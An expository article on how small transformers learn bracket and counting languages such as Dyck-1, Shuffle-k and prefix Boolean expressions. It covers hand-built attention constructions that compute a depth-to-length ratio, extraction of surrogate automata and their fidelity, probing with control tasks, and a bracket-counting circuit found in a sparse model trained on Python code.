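# Extracting counters and stacks from transformers trained on bracket and counting languages

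## Bracket languages, counters, stacks and the idea of extraction

A formal language is a set of strings over a fixed alphabet of symbols, with an exact rule for which strings belong. Correctly nested bracket strings form one such language, which includes `(())()` but not `())(`. Computer scientists classify formal languages by the memory a machine needs to decide whether a string belongs. Some languages need only a fixed number of internal states, while others need a counter that can grow without limit, or a stack, which is a pile of symbols that the machine can change only at the top.

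Transformers, the neural networks behind present-day large language models, have no built-in counter or stack. Yet small transformers learn to handle many bracket and counting languages, at least on strings that resemble their training data. Researchers have tried to work out what these networks compute, and some have converted a trained network into a simpler machine that a person can read. Formal languages suit this work because the experimenter knows the right answer for every string. They also connect the experiments to proofs about which languages transformers can handle. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023) surveyed these proofs in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* and found that seemingly contradictory results often rest on different assumptions about the network.

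### Three machines, traced by hand

An alphabet is a finite, non-empty set of symbols, a string is a finite sequence of them, and a language is any finite or infinite set of strings. A recogniser is a device that accepts or rejects a string. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues, 2024) uses these definitions, which are standard.

A **finite automaton** is a recogniser with a fixed, finite set of states and a table that gives the next state from the current state and input symbol. For round brackets nested at most two deep, three states are enough, named 0, 1 and 2 after the number of brackets currently open. An opening bracket moves the machine up one state, a closing bracket moves it down one, and the machine accepts if it ends in state 0. On `(())` it passes through 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 and accepts. On `((()))` it reaches state 2 after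 two symbols and rejects because the table has no entry for a third opening bracket. A language is regular if some finite automaton recognises it.

A **counter automaton** is a finite-state machine with one or more integer counters. *On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata* (Merrill, 2020) uses a definition from the 1960s, in which each step depends on the current symbol, the machine's state, and whether each counter is zero. The machine then updates its state and either adds a constant to each counter or resets it. For example, the language aⁿbⁿ contains every string of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. To recognize it, the machine adds 1 for each a and subtracts 1 for each b, and its states record whether the b's have begun. On `aabb`, the counter runs 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 and the machine accepts. On `aaba`, the a after the b sends the machine into a state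 from which it never accepts.

Merrill's machines work in real time, taking one step per input symbol. Given unlimited time, a machine with two counters can compute anything a general-purpose computer can, so the claim that a language "needs a stack" applies only to real-time machines.

A **pushdown automaton** has finite states and an unbounded stack. To check strings with round and square brackets, it pushes each opening bracket onto the stack. At each closing bracket, it removes the top of the stack if the types match and rejects the string if they do not. On `([])`, the stack holds `(`, then `([`, then `(`, and then nothing, so the machine accepts. On `([)]`, the machine rejects at the third symbol because it is a round closing bracket and the top of the stack is a square opening bracket.

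The last two machines are closely related. *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2019) defines a one-counter automaton as a pushdown automaton whose stack can hold only one kind of symbol. The only information in such a stack is its height.

### The languages and the memory they need

The depth of a bracket string at a given position is the number of brackets opened so far minus the number closed so far. The stack top is the most recently opened bracket that is still unclosed. Dyck-k is the language of correctly nested strings with k types of bracket and no limit on depth, and Dyck-(k,D) contains only the Dyck-k strings whose depth never exceeds D. In Shuffle-k, each of the k bracket types must balance on its own, but different types may cross. Prefix Boolean expressions are logical formulas with each operator written before its arguments, so "(not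 0) and 1" becomes `∧ ~ 0 1`.

| Language | A string inside | A string outside | Memory for a real-time recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-(1,2) | `(())()` | `((()))` | 3 finite states |
| Dyck-(2,3) | `([()])` | `([)]` | 15 finite states |
| aⁿbⁿ | `aabb` | `aaba` | one counter |
| Dyck-1 | `(()())` | `())(` | one counter |
| Prefix Boolean expressions | `∧ ~ 0 1` | `~ 1 0` | one counter |
| Shuffle-2 | `([)]` | `([)` | two counters |
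| Dyck-2 | `([])` | `([)]` | a stack |

Notation varies between papers. *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* (Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal, 2020) uses D_n for Dyck-(1,n), with a and b in place of the brackets. Other papers use "Dyck-2" for a single bracket type nested two deep, which is Dyck-(1,2) in the table.

A single counter is enough to recognize Dyck-1. The machine adds 1 for an opening bracket and subtracts 1 for a closing one. It rejects if a closing bracket arrives while the counter is at zero, and otherwise accepts if the counter is zero at the end. The zero test at each closing bracket excludes strings like `())(`, which has equal numbers of each bracket. No finite automaton can recognize Dyck-1, because nesting depth has no limit and a finite set of states can track only finitely many depths.

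Depth alone is not enough to recognise Dyck-2, which has two types of bracket. Suppose a machine keeps one counter for round brackets and one for square brackets. Both counters stand at 1 after `([` and after `[(`, but in Dyck-2 the only legal closing bracket is square after `([` and round after `[(`. The counters don't record the order in which the brackets opened. The machine accepts any string in which both counters return to zero without going below it, including both `([])` and `([)]`, so it recognises Shuffle-2.

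A counting argument shows that counters cannot store the order of the opening brackets. A real-time machine with k counters can reach only about nᵏ different configurations after n symbols. There are 2ⁿ sequences of n opening brackets of two types, and each requires a different sequence of closing brackets. Once n is large enough, two different opening sequences must leave the machine in the same configuration. It then has to treat every continuation of the two alike, so it will be wrong for one of them. Merrill uses the same argument to show that counter machines cannot evaluate Boolean expressions.

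They can, however, check whether such expressions are well formed. The counter starts at zero, and each symbol adds the number of arguments it takes minus one: +1 for "and", 0 for "not", −1 for a value. On `∧ ~ 0 1` the counter runs 1, 1, 0, −1. The expression is well formed if the counter reaches −1 at the last symbol and not before. A network could therefore judge syntax perfectly with one number in memory and no representation of which argument belongs to which operator. Merrill draws this lesson for interpretability, and it applies to any network that scores well on these languages.

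Dyck-(k,D) is regular for every k and D because the depth limit allows only finitely many possible stack contents, and a machine can use one state for each. Dyck-(2,3) needs 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 states. The number grows quickly, though. Dyck-(20,10), which appears in several experiments on transformers, requires about 11 trillion states, so only a description that uses a stack would be readable.

Early experiments also found a difference between counter and stack languages. In 2019, Suzgun and colleagues trained very small LSTMs, an older type of network that updates an internal memory cell at every symbol, on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 52 to 100. Over ten runs, the median score was 100% on Dyck-1 and 99.35% on Shuffle-2, but 0.20% on Dyck-2. The Dyck-2 networks had only four hidden units, so their score is weak evidence about what larger ones could learn.

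### One layer of a transformer

Unlike an LSTM, a transformer has no obvious place to keep a counter. Going through one transformer layer in order helps show why. This account follows *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of hand-built transformer constructions.

The network first turns each token, here a single bracket or letter, into a vector, which is a list of numbers. It usually adds a second vector, the **positional encoding**, that depends only on the token's position in the string. The attention part of the layer then computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for each token. To produce its output at position i, the layer multiplies the query at i with the key at each position j, which gives a score for every j. The softmax function turns these scores into **attention weights**, positive numbers that sum to 1. The output at i is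 the sum of the **value vectors**, each multiplied by its weight. If the values at three positions are the single numbers 2, 0 and −1, and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the output is 0.8.

In these models, a **causal mask** sets the weight of every later position to zero, so position i draws only on itself and earlier positions. The layer adds the attention output to the vector already at position i. A **feed-forward part**, a small two-step network with a simple non-linear function in the middle, then processes each position separately. It can compare and combine numbers at one position, but only attention moves information between positions. Most models also rescale the vectors at certain points (layer normalisation). A full transformer stacks several of these attention and feed-forward layers.

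Two extreme settings of the attention weights are useful for processing bracket languages. When nearly all the weight falls on one earlier position, the layer in effect copies that position's value vector, which is one way to read the top of the stack. When all the weights are equal, the layer averages the value vectors, and a network can recover information about depth from an average over brackets.

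Bhattamishra and colleagues point out that a transformer with a causal mask but no positional encoding or start marker produces identical outputs at all four positions of the string `((((`, so it cannot detect that it has reached a depth limit. The tokens are all the same, so their value vectors are too, and any weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector. A distinct start marker or a positional encoding removes this particular obstacle.

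Transformers "start computation from scratch at each step", as Bhattamishra and colleagues put it. At the hundredth bracket, the network has no stored depth from the ninety-ninth to update, so it has to compute the depth afresh from all hundred tokens. Some intermediate results can still travel forward, because a second layer can read what the first layer computed at earlier positions. But each hand-over uses up a layer, so a four-layer network allows at most four, however long the string is. A counter automaton, by contrast, makes one update per symbol, without limit. Whatever plays the part of a counter or a stack in a transformer must therefore work differently, which is why finding it takes some effort.

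### Two ways to train, and why the choice matters

Researchers have trained networks on these languages in two main ways. In **whole-string classification**, the network processes a complete string and outputs whether it is in the language, which exactly matches the definition of a recogniser. In **next-symbol prediction**, the network sees only valid strings, and at every position it must output the full set of symbols that could legally come next. Butoi and colleagues define this set formally. A symbol *a* belongs to the set after a prefix *u* if some continuation *v* makes *uav* a string of the language, and the end-of-string marker belongs to the set if *u* is itself in the language.

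The second task distinguishes Dyck-2 from Shuffle-2 on the string `([])`, but classification does not. The string belongs to both languages, so a classifier should accept it in either case. But after `([`, the only legal closing bracket in Dyck-2 is `]`, while Shuffle-2 allows either `]` or `)`, so the training targets differ.

A perfect next-symbol predictor can easily be turned into a recogniser that rejects a string as soon as a symbol falls outside the predicted set, and accepts it if the end marker is in the predicted set when the string ends. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024), a theoretical study of a rival architecture, uses this conversion and notes that a model unable to recognise a language cannot predict its legal continuations either. Trained networks are rarely perfect, however, so success at one task does not guarantee success at the other.

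Classification needs negative examples, and the result depends on how one makes them. Most random bracket strings are so unlike valid ones that a network can reject them on superficial grounds. Bhattamishra and colleagues cite earlier work in which LSTMs learned Dyck-1 from randomly sampled strings and then failed on deliberately difficult ones. Butoi and colleagues draw half of their candidate negatives at random and make the other half by applying a few random edits to valid strings. A network that always gives the same answer scores 50% on a balanced classification test, but close to zero on the measure used by Bhattamishra and colleagues, which counts a string as correct only if the predicted set is right at every position.

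In a third task, **language modelling**, the model learns to predict a probability distribution over the next symbol, as large language models do. Any finite sample of Dyck-1 has some greatest depth, say 12, so it is equally consistent with Dyck-(1,12), and a model trained on it cannot determine which language the experimenter intended. Next-symbol targets remove this ambiguity because they mark another opening bracket as legal at depth 12.

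On these grounds Bhattamishra and colleagues argue that next-symbol prediction is the more robust test, but later evidence is less clear. Butoi and colleagues trained five-layer transformers as classifiers on 18 languages, with and without the other two tasks as additional training signals. No additional signal helped consistently, and classification alone was most often best. Their transformers also did poorly on Dyck-(2,3), a language with only 15 states. After training on strings of up to 40 symbols, the best of forty models correctly classified 82% of test strings of up to 500 symbols, while the best simple recurrent network reached 100%. The transformer had the most trouble with invalid strings one or two edits away from a valid one.

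We think success under next-symbol prediction shows that a network can learn the computation when training supplies the right answer at every position, but not that it would learn the same computation from yes-or-no labels. The two set-ups measure different things, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

### Surrogates and fidelity

Extracting a machine from a network means building a simpler machine, such as an automaton, a grammar or a short program, that stands in for the network. This simpler machine is called the surrogate. Accuracy compares either the network or the surrogate with the language the network was meant to learn. **Fidelity** is the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the network give the same answer.

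High accuracy in both a network and its surrogate does not guarantee high fidelity. If each classifies 90 of 100 test strings correctly, they agree on all 100 when they fail on the same ten strings, but on only 80 when they fail on different ones. Similarly, if a network trained on Dyck-1 gives wrong answers beyond depth 10, a one-counter automaton for Dyck-1 describes the language perfectly but misdescribes the network at those depths, where its behaviour is of most interest. A finite automaton that reproduces the network's mistakes would be the better surrogate, even though no finite automaton recognises Dyck-1.

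Fidelity also depends on the strings used to measure it. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) trained two-layer transformers on Dyck-(20,10), replaced parts of the second attention layer with simpler approximations, and measured how often the simplified and original models made the same prediction. They matched fairly closely on test strings similar to the training data, and consistently less well on kinds of strings not seen in training. On deeper strings, the original models reached about 75% accuracy. One of the simplified versions failed on some unfamiliar strings that the original handled correctly, so anyone who studied only that version would have underestimated the original network.

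Two machines can give the same answers by different means. For example, a pushdown automaton and a table with 15 states both recognise Dyck-(2,3). Even if a transformer agrees with them on every tested string, input-output comparisons alone cannot show whether it contains anything that resembles either one, so we also have to examine its internal vectors.

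## How attention computes nesting depth by averaging

At each position, a transformer can compute the **depth-to-length ratio**, which is the nesting depth divided by the number of tokens read so far. This lets it track depth without storing it as a whole number. Bhattamishra and colleagues derived the ratio in a proof that a transformer can recognise every Shuffle-k language, then found it in small networks they had trained. The ratio explains much of what these networks do well and several of their failures.

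### The construction on one bracket type

The hand-built network for Dyck-1 needs vectors of only two numbers. An opening bracket becomes [+1, −1] and a closing bracket becomes [−1, +1]. All the key vectors are zero, so every attention score is zero and softmax gives every visible token the same weight, 1/i at position i. The value vectors are copies of the bracket vectors, so the attention output is their average. Its first number is the count of opening brackets minus closing brackets, divided by i, and its second number is the negative of the first.

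On the string `(()(`, the first number develops like this:

| Position | Bracket | Value | Depth (sum of values) | Ratio (attention output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(` | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | `(` | +1 | 2 | 2/2 = 1 |
| 3 | `)` | −1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 4 | `(` | +1 | 2 | 2/4 = 1/2 |

The ratio is not the depth itself. Between positions 1 and 2, the depth doubles but the ratio stays the same, and positions 2 and 4 have the same depth but different ratios. The sign of the ratio is still enough for Dyck-1, because dividing by a positive number never changes a sign and a one-counter automaton for this language only tests whether its counter is zero.

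The feed-forward part determines the sign with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The first of the two resulting numbers is positive if more brackets have opened than closed, and the second is positive if more have closed than opened. In a valid string, the second number stays at zero, and both are zero at the end.

The invalid string `())(` has depths 1, 0, −1, 0 and ratios 1, 0, −1/3, 0. Its last ratio is zero, as it would be at the end of a balanced string, and only the negative ratio at position 3 shows that the string is invalid. This doesn't matter in next-symbol prediction, where the network produces an output at every position. An opening bracket is always legal, a closing bracket is legal if the ratio is positive, and the end marker is legal if the ratio is zero, so one layer is enough.

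A whole-string classifier gives its answer at the last position, so it needs a second layer to carry information about earlier mistakes there. In Yang and colleagues' version, the first feed-forward part records how far the ratio falls below zero at each position, which for `())(` gives 0, 0, 1/3, 0. The second attention layer averages these numbers, giving 1/12 at the last position. A positive average means that the depth fell below zero somewhere in the string. Yang and colleagues also cite a proof that no single-layer transformer of fixed size can recognise Dyck languages at all lengths.

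### More counters and unequal steps

For Shuffle-k, the construction uses k pairs of numbers, one for each bracket type, and each bracket has zeros in the pairs for other types. After each successive bracket in `([)]`, the ratio for round brackets is 1, 1/2, 0, 0 and the ratio for square brackets is 0, 1/2, 1/3, 0. Neither ratio goes negative and both end at zero, so the string belongs to Shuffle-2. The outputs after `([` and `[(` are identical, 1/2 for each type, because an average does not depend on order. Like a pair of counters, these averages are enough to recognize Shuffle-2 but not Dyck-2, which needs another mechanism to find the top of the stack.

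For prefix Boolean expressions, each symbol's value is the number of arguments it takes minus one, as in the counter machine for the same language, and a special start symbol adds 1. On `∧ ~ 0 1`, the running count from the start symbol onward is 1, 2, 2, 1, 0. Dividing each count by the number of tokens so far gives 1, 1, 2/3, 1/4, 0.

Bhattamishra and colleagues' acceptance test for this language is slightly too weak, because it requires only that the count never go negative and that it end at zero. The string `0 ∧ 1` has counts 1, 0, 1, 0 and would pass, although it is not a prefix expression. The test must also require the count to stay above zero until the last symbol. This condition is easy to add, since the ReLU already distinguishes positive from zero. Its omission doesn't affect the experiments, where a count of zero means that only the end marker is legal.

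The same method covers any machine in which each symbol adds a fixed amount to each counter. The value vectors store these amounts. The method does not cover counter automata that reset a counter or whose updates depend on more than the current symbol.

### What the trained networks contain

Bhattamishra and colleagues trained their networks on next-symbol prediction, typically with 10,000 strings of up to 50 symbols per language. The networks had at most four layers, four attention heads (attention units that work in parallel within a layer) and vectors of 2 to 32 numbers. A single layer with a single head could generalise well on languages such as Shuffle-k and Boolean expressions. The researchers closely examined the smallest network that generalised well on Shuffle-2 and the smallest that did so on Boolean expressions with three operators.

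In both networks, the attention weights were nearly uniform. In the Shuffle-2 network, the value vectors of an opening bracket and its matching closing bracket had opposite signs and similar sizes. Individual coordinates of the attention output had a correlation of about 0.99 with the expected ratios, and different coordinates tracked round and square brackets. A network trained on Shuffle-4 showed the same pattern for four bracket types.

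These observations are less independent than they look, because uniform weights and opposite values produce the ratio by simple arithmetic. The weights and values are the main finding, and the correlation confirms that little else interferes. The correlation is still stronger evidence here than it would normally be, because earlier brackets can affect a one-layer network's prediction only through the attention output, so any information about depth that the network uses must come from there. This argument does not apply to deeper networks, where researchers need probes and ablations to establish whether a network uses a depth signal.

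The Boolean network's value for a three-argument operator was almost three times its value for a one-argument operator, whereas the construction uses 2 and 0. The trained values therefore seem to follow the number of arguments rather than that number minus one. Bhattamishra and colleagues count this as agreement with their construction, and a constant shift can reconcile the two. Adding 1 to every token's value raises the average by exactly 1 at every position, and the feed-forward part can subtract that 1. A network with shifted values would therefore do the same computation, and the correlation with the ratio would be just as high.

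### Accuracy on longer strings

The researchers compared three ways of giving the networks information about token order. Some networks had only the causal mask. Others also had absolute positional encodings, which assign a vector to each position, or relative ones, which depend on the distance between two tokens.

| Language and network | Up to 50 symbols | 51 to 100 | 101 to 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
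| Shuffle-2, mask only | 100% | 100% | 93.0% |
| Shuffle-2, absolute encodings | 100% | 85.2% | 63.3% |
| Shuffle-2, relative encodings | 100% | 51.6% | 3.8% |
| Shuffle-2, LSTM | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Boolean (3 operators), mask only | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Boolean (3 operators), absolute encodings | 100% | 90.6% | 51.3% |
| Boolean (3 operators), relative encodings | 100% | 96.0% | 68.4% |
| Boolean (3 operators), LSTM | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |

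All the networks were perfect at the lengths they had trained on, so they differed only on longer strings. The networks without positional encodings did best, which fits the averaging account because a plain average doesn't need positions. Bhattamishra and colleagues suggest that the other networks failed because the longer test strings used encodings that were absent from training. Absolute encodings did better than relative ones on one of the two languages and worse on the other, so the results don't favor either.

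The gap was wider on the language aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which has equal numbers of a's, b's and c's in that order. At up to three times the training length, the mask-only networks scored 100% and those with absolute encodings scored 5.3%. On plain Dyck-1, both kinds of network scored 100% at every length.

These figures are favourable because each is the mean of the five best settings in a search over network sizes and learning rates, and because training stopped early if a network performed perfectly on all the length ranges, including the long ones. They show what a small transformer can achieve on these languages, but a single ordinary training run might well do worse.

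### The shrinking gap between depth 0 and depth 1

With one bracket open, the ratio is 0.2 at position 5 and about 0.002 at position 501. It approaches zero as the string grows but never reaches it. The zero test is a more serious obstacle than numerical precision. Bhattamishra and colleagues point out that r bits suffice for lengths exponential in r, so precision is a fairly mild problem.

A feed-forward block made of ReLUs computes a continuous function, so its output cannot jump from 0 to 1 at zero. Yang and colleagues instead use a ramp that outputs 0 for inputs at or below zero, then rises linearly to 1 at a small chosen value ε. Suppose ε is 1/50, which suits strings of up to 50 symbols. At position 49, one unclosed bracket gives an average of 1/49, so the ramp outputs 1. At position 101, the average is 1/101 and the output is about 0.495, so a network with a cut-off of 0.5 would treat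 the bracket as closed. A smaller ε makes the ramp steeper, but the same error occurs on longer strings.

For strings of length n, Yang and colleagues use a ramp of width 1/n to test the final balance and one of width 1/n² to test the averaged error signal. Because these widths shrink as n grows, a network with fixed weights cannot give a clean yes or no at every length. It can produce the right numbers, but someone outside the network has to check whether they are exactly zero. The drop to 93.0% on the longest Shuffle-2 strings is what one would expect if the learned ramp were slightly too shallow, though the experiments did not test this.

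Layer normalisation may help. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and rescales the vector to a fixed length. This turns the pair [r, −r] into [1, −1] for every positive r, however small, if we ignore a small constant that practical versions add for stability. *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier use of this effect. In 2022, Chiang and Cholak built transformers that correctly decide whether a bit string of any length has an odd number of 1s, but their output probabilities drift towards one half as the string grows. Adding layer normalisation kept the probabilities away from one half. The hand-built bracket network has no normalisation, but the trained ones did, so normalisation could be one reason the trained networks handled strings two or three times the training length.

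Recovering the count is harder than testing its sign. Shaffy and colleagues analysed a single attention layer that has to report the number of spaces in a string of at most L characters, using its output at the boundary token that ends the string. If the string is n spaces followed by the boundary token, the attention output lies a fraction n/(n+γ) of the way from the boundary token's vector to the space's vector, where γ is the attention weight on the boundary token relative to one space. With γ = 1, the counts 0, 1, 2 and 3 land at 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. A linear read-out needs equal steps between counts, but these steps shrink quickly.

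The steps are nearly equal only if γ is very large, of order L². The read-out must then magnify tiny differences by the same factor. Shaffy and colleagues prove that the count can be recovered after rounding, but that the largest vector in the network must grow in proportion to L. Normalisation after the attention step changes the rate to L^(3/2). If the network can also learn to rescale the normalised vector, the rate falls to L^(3/4), which is slower than without normalisation. These results identify which weights would work but don't establish whether training produces them.

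A network that matches brackets has this harder problem because it must compare depths. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* describes a two-layer algorithm in which the first attention layer computes the same depth-to-length ratio, and the feed-forward part must then turn that ratio into a distinct vector for each depth.

### Depth limits and remainders

Dyck-(1,2) is Dyck-1 with the added rule that no bracket may open at depth 2. The sign of the ratio is not enough to enforce this rule, because the ratio is 1 after both `(` and `((`, but another opening bracket is legal only after `(`. Adding layers does not help without positional encodings or a start marker.

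Even when the tokens vary, the ratio is ambiguous. After `()(` the depth is 1 and after `()()((` it is 2, but the ratio is 1/3 both times. A start token can solve both problems. If the start token's value is −1.5 and the weights stay equal, the attention output is the depth minus 1.5, divided by the number of tokens including the start token. This output is negative at depths 0 and 1 and positive at depth 2, so a sign test can also check the depth limit. The output is −1/8 after `()(` and +1/14 after `()()((`.

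Bhattamishra and colleagues tested networks with and without positional encodings on these depth-limited languages, training them on strings of up to 100 symbols. On Dyck-(1,2), which has a depth limit of 2, the mask-only networks scored 7.8% at the training lengths. Positional encodings raised this to 74.6%, but the score fell to 3.1% on strings of 102 to 200 symbols. With a depth limit of 12, the networks with encodings scored 95.8% at the training lengths and 1.5% beyond them. LSTMs scored 100% on all of these tests. Transformers do much better on Dyck-1, even though a three-state automaton can recognize Dyck-(1,2). Dyck-1 requires only a comparison with zero, which suits an average, whereas the automaton relies on step-by-step updates.

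Averaging is also a poor way to compute remainders. Whether a string contains an even number of 1s doesn't depend on the sign of any ratio, and a mask-only network produces the same output at every position in a string of all 1s. On this task, known as parity, transformers with positional encodings scored 68.7% at the training lengths and 0% on longer strings. On the language of even-length strings of a's, an encoding that alternates between two values scored 100% at both the training lengths and longer ones, but the same encoding scored 0% when the length had to be a multiple of four. A suitable positional encoding can thus supply the remainder directly, but only for the period built into it.

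Star-free languages are regular languages that do not require counting remainders. Theorists rank them by how many layers of nested sequence it takes to describe them, and Dyck-(1,n) has rank n. Bhattamishra and colleagues tentatively hypothesised from their tests on regular languages that transformers generalise on star-free languages of rank 1 but struggle with those of higher rank.

### Why one layer cannot reset the count

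Reset-Dyck-1 tests whether a model can reset its count, an operation that counter automata have but plain averaging lacks. The language adds a symbol `#` to Dyck-1. Everything before the last `#` is ignored, and the brackets after it must form a valid Dyck-1 string.

The strings `((#()` and `#((()` each contain three opening brackets, one closing bracket and one `#`, and both end in a closing bracket. A one-layer network without positional encodings therefore computes the same weighted average for both and must make the same prediction. But the current depth is 0 after the first string and 2 after the second, so a closing bracket is legal only after the second.

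Positional encodings make the two averages different, but they don't provide a reset. In a single layer, the attention score for an earlier bracket depends only on that bracket, the current token and their positions. It doesn't depend on whether a `#` comes between them, so the network cannot ignore exactly the brackets that the `#` should cancel.

The experimental results match this analysis. On strings of the training lengths, one-layer networks scored 45.1% with the mask alone and 55.8% with positional encodings. Two-layer networks scored 100% in both cases, and still exceeded 99% on longer strings. With two layers, the second layer's input vectors can contain information about earlier tokens. If a string has just one `#`, for instance, the first layer can mark every bracket after it and the second layer can count only the marked brackets. Bhattamishra and colleagues did not examine how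 their two-layer networks solved the task, so it is unknown whether the networks used a method like this.

### A bracket counter in a model trained on code

The experiments so far used networks trained only on strings from a formal language, but heads that count by spreading their attention also occur in models trained on ordinary data. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) reports such heads in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, as early as the first layer. These heads respond to how often some feature has appeared. The start-of-text token acts as the boundary token, absorbing the attention that would otherwise go to the counted items.

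In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI traced a bracket counter in full. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. Each part of such a network connects to few others, so its computations are easier to follow from input to output. One test task was to close a Python list with `]` if it was flat and `]]` if it was nested.

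To find the parts responsible, they searched for the smallest set that could still do the task while every other part stayed frozen at its average value. The resulting circuit works in three steps:

1. The token `[` writes a signal into three entries of its vector.
2. A head in layer 2 combines these into a single value that is active at every opening bracket. Its queries are nearly zero and its keys are constant, so its attention is uniform and it averages this value over the whole context. The average goes into one entry of the vector at each position, and Gao and colleagues identify its size with nesting depth.
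3. A head in layer 4 turns this number into a yes-or-no signal. It uses the number as its query and has a strong attention sink, a learned term that takes up the attention weight when no token scores highly. In a flat list the sink wins and the head contributes almost nothing. In a nested list the score exceeds the sink, and the head's output favours `]]`.

The first two steps closely resemble the construction for Dyck-1, except that the description mentions no negative value for closing brackets. As described, the circuit therefore measures the share of tokens that are opening brackets, which equals the depth-to-length ratio only if no bracket has closed yet. This was good enough for the examples in the task.

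Gao and colleagues used the circuit to design inputs that would mislead the model. If the head averages over everything in the context, stray opening brackets should count towards the depth too. When the researchers put unmatched brackets in a code comment before a flat list, the model closed the list with `]]`. A real parser would ignore the comment and start afresh at the new list, much like the reset in Reset-Dyck-1.

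The other prediction follows from the division by length. Two opening brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, the same as one opening bracket among 10 tokens, but among 200 tokens they give only 0.01. A fixed threshold should therefore misclassify a long nested list as flat. When the researchers made nested lists very long, the model, with no parts removed, wrongly predicted a single `]`. The errors closely followed the fall in the depth signal.

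These tests are more demanding than a correlation because they involved predicting errors on inputs outside the original task. Still, Gao and colleagues picked this circuit partly because it looked simple, and they simplified it further by removing a layer 3 component that largely repeated what layer 2 did. They say they are "reasonably confident" of the account, but only for inputs like those in the task.

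Long lists also misled dense models of similar capability, whose weights are mostly nonzero. This makes it more likely that dense models average their brackets too, but a different mechanism could also get worse as the context grows. Settling this would require finding the depth signal in a dense model's hidden states and changing it.

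## Reading depth from hidden states and testing whether it is used

A **hidden state** is the vector at one position of the string after a given layer. To find out whether it contains the nesting depth, researchers train a **probe**, a small classifier that predicts the depth from the hidden state. They run the network on many strings, record the hidden state and true depth at every position, fit the probe on some of these pairs without changing the network's weights, and test it on the rest. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries for each possible depth, using a different set of weights each time, and outputs the depth with the highest sum.

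A good score shows that a probe can recover the depth from the vector. But the probe may have done much of the computation itself, and the network may never use the information. Researchers use control tasks to check how much the probe contributed, and ablations to check whether the network depends on the information.

### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that read grammatical properties from language models. Their control tasks give each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. For a task with 45 parts of speech, "dog" might get label 17 in every sentence. Because the labels are unrelated to grammar, a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. **Selectivity** is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

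They tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and scored 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The probes did about equally well on the real task, but the larger one could memorise almost any labelling, so its score is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

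This control does not work for brackets. Dyck-1 has only two symbols, so a probe would have only two labels to memorise. The current symbol is usually easy to read from the hidden state, so the probe would score close to 100% on the control task. Even a perfect depth probe would then have a selectivity of about zero.

### Depth in networks trained on Shuffle-k

In *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2025), Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn probed transformers with one layer and four attention heads. The transformers had learned to predict the next symbol in Dyck-1, Shuffle-2, Shuffle-4 and Shuffle-6 from 10,000 strings of 2 to 50 symbols. The researchers trained a separate probe for each bracket type to read how many brackets of that type were open. They call this number the depth of a stack, although these languages need only counters.

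They also tested the probe on a transformer compiled from a known program. The compiler, Tracr, translates programs in RASP, a small language modelled on transformer operations, into network weights. The experimenter knows which quantities a compiled network computes and can compare the probe's output with the correct values. This test can validate the probing method, but it can't show that a trained network computes depth in the same way.

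As a control, Tiwari and colleagues randomised the depth labels. *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (Singh, 2026) lists some of the resulting selectivities, each for a single bracket type: 48.8% for Dyck-1, 68.7% for Shuffle-2, 83.6% for Shuffle-4 and 85.8% for Shuffle-6. Surprisingly, depth seems easier to read when the network has more counters to track. Tiwari and colleagues suggest this is because each counter changes less often. In Shuffle-6, only about one symbol in six belongs to a given type, so that type's depth stays the same for longer.

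Fewer changes would clearly help a machine that updates a stored count, because each update can introduce an error. It is less clear why they would help a one-layer transformer, which has no stored count.

The distribution of depths is another possible explanation. Bhattamishra and colleagues, whose set-up these studies follow, generated Shuffle-k training strings as properly nested strings with k bracket types, and changed only the targets so that crossing brackets counted as legal. The open brackets in such a string are divided among the k types, so with four open brackets and six equally likely types, a given type has depth 0, 1 or 2 about 98% of the time. Most labels are then very small, and a probe can score well without distinguishing larger depths.

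A calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose the total depth is equally likely to be any integer from 0 to 7, and each open bracket is equally likely to be of any type. A probe that had only a **zero flag**, a yes-or-no signal for whether the depth is above zero, could output 0 when the flag is off and the most common positive depth when it is on.

| Language | Positions at depth 0 (calculated) | Accuracy from a zero flag (calculated) | Selectivity tabulated by Singh |
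|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 12.5% | 25% | 48.8% |
| Shuffle-2 | 25% | 49% | 68.7% |
| Shuffle-4 | 45% | 77% | 83.6% |
| Shuffle-6 | 58% | 87% | 85.8% |

The calculated columns use an invented distribution of depths, so only the direction of the trend matters. Accuracy would rise with k even if the hidden states contained only zero flags.

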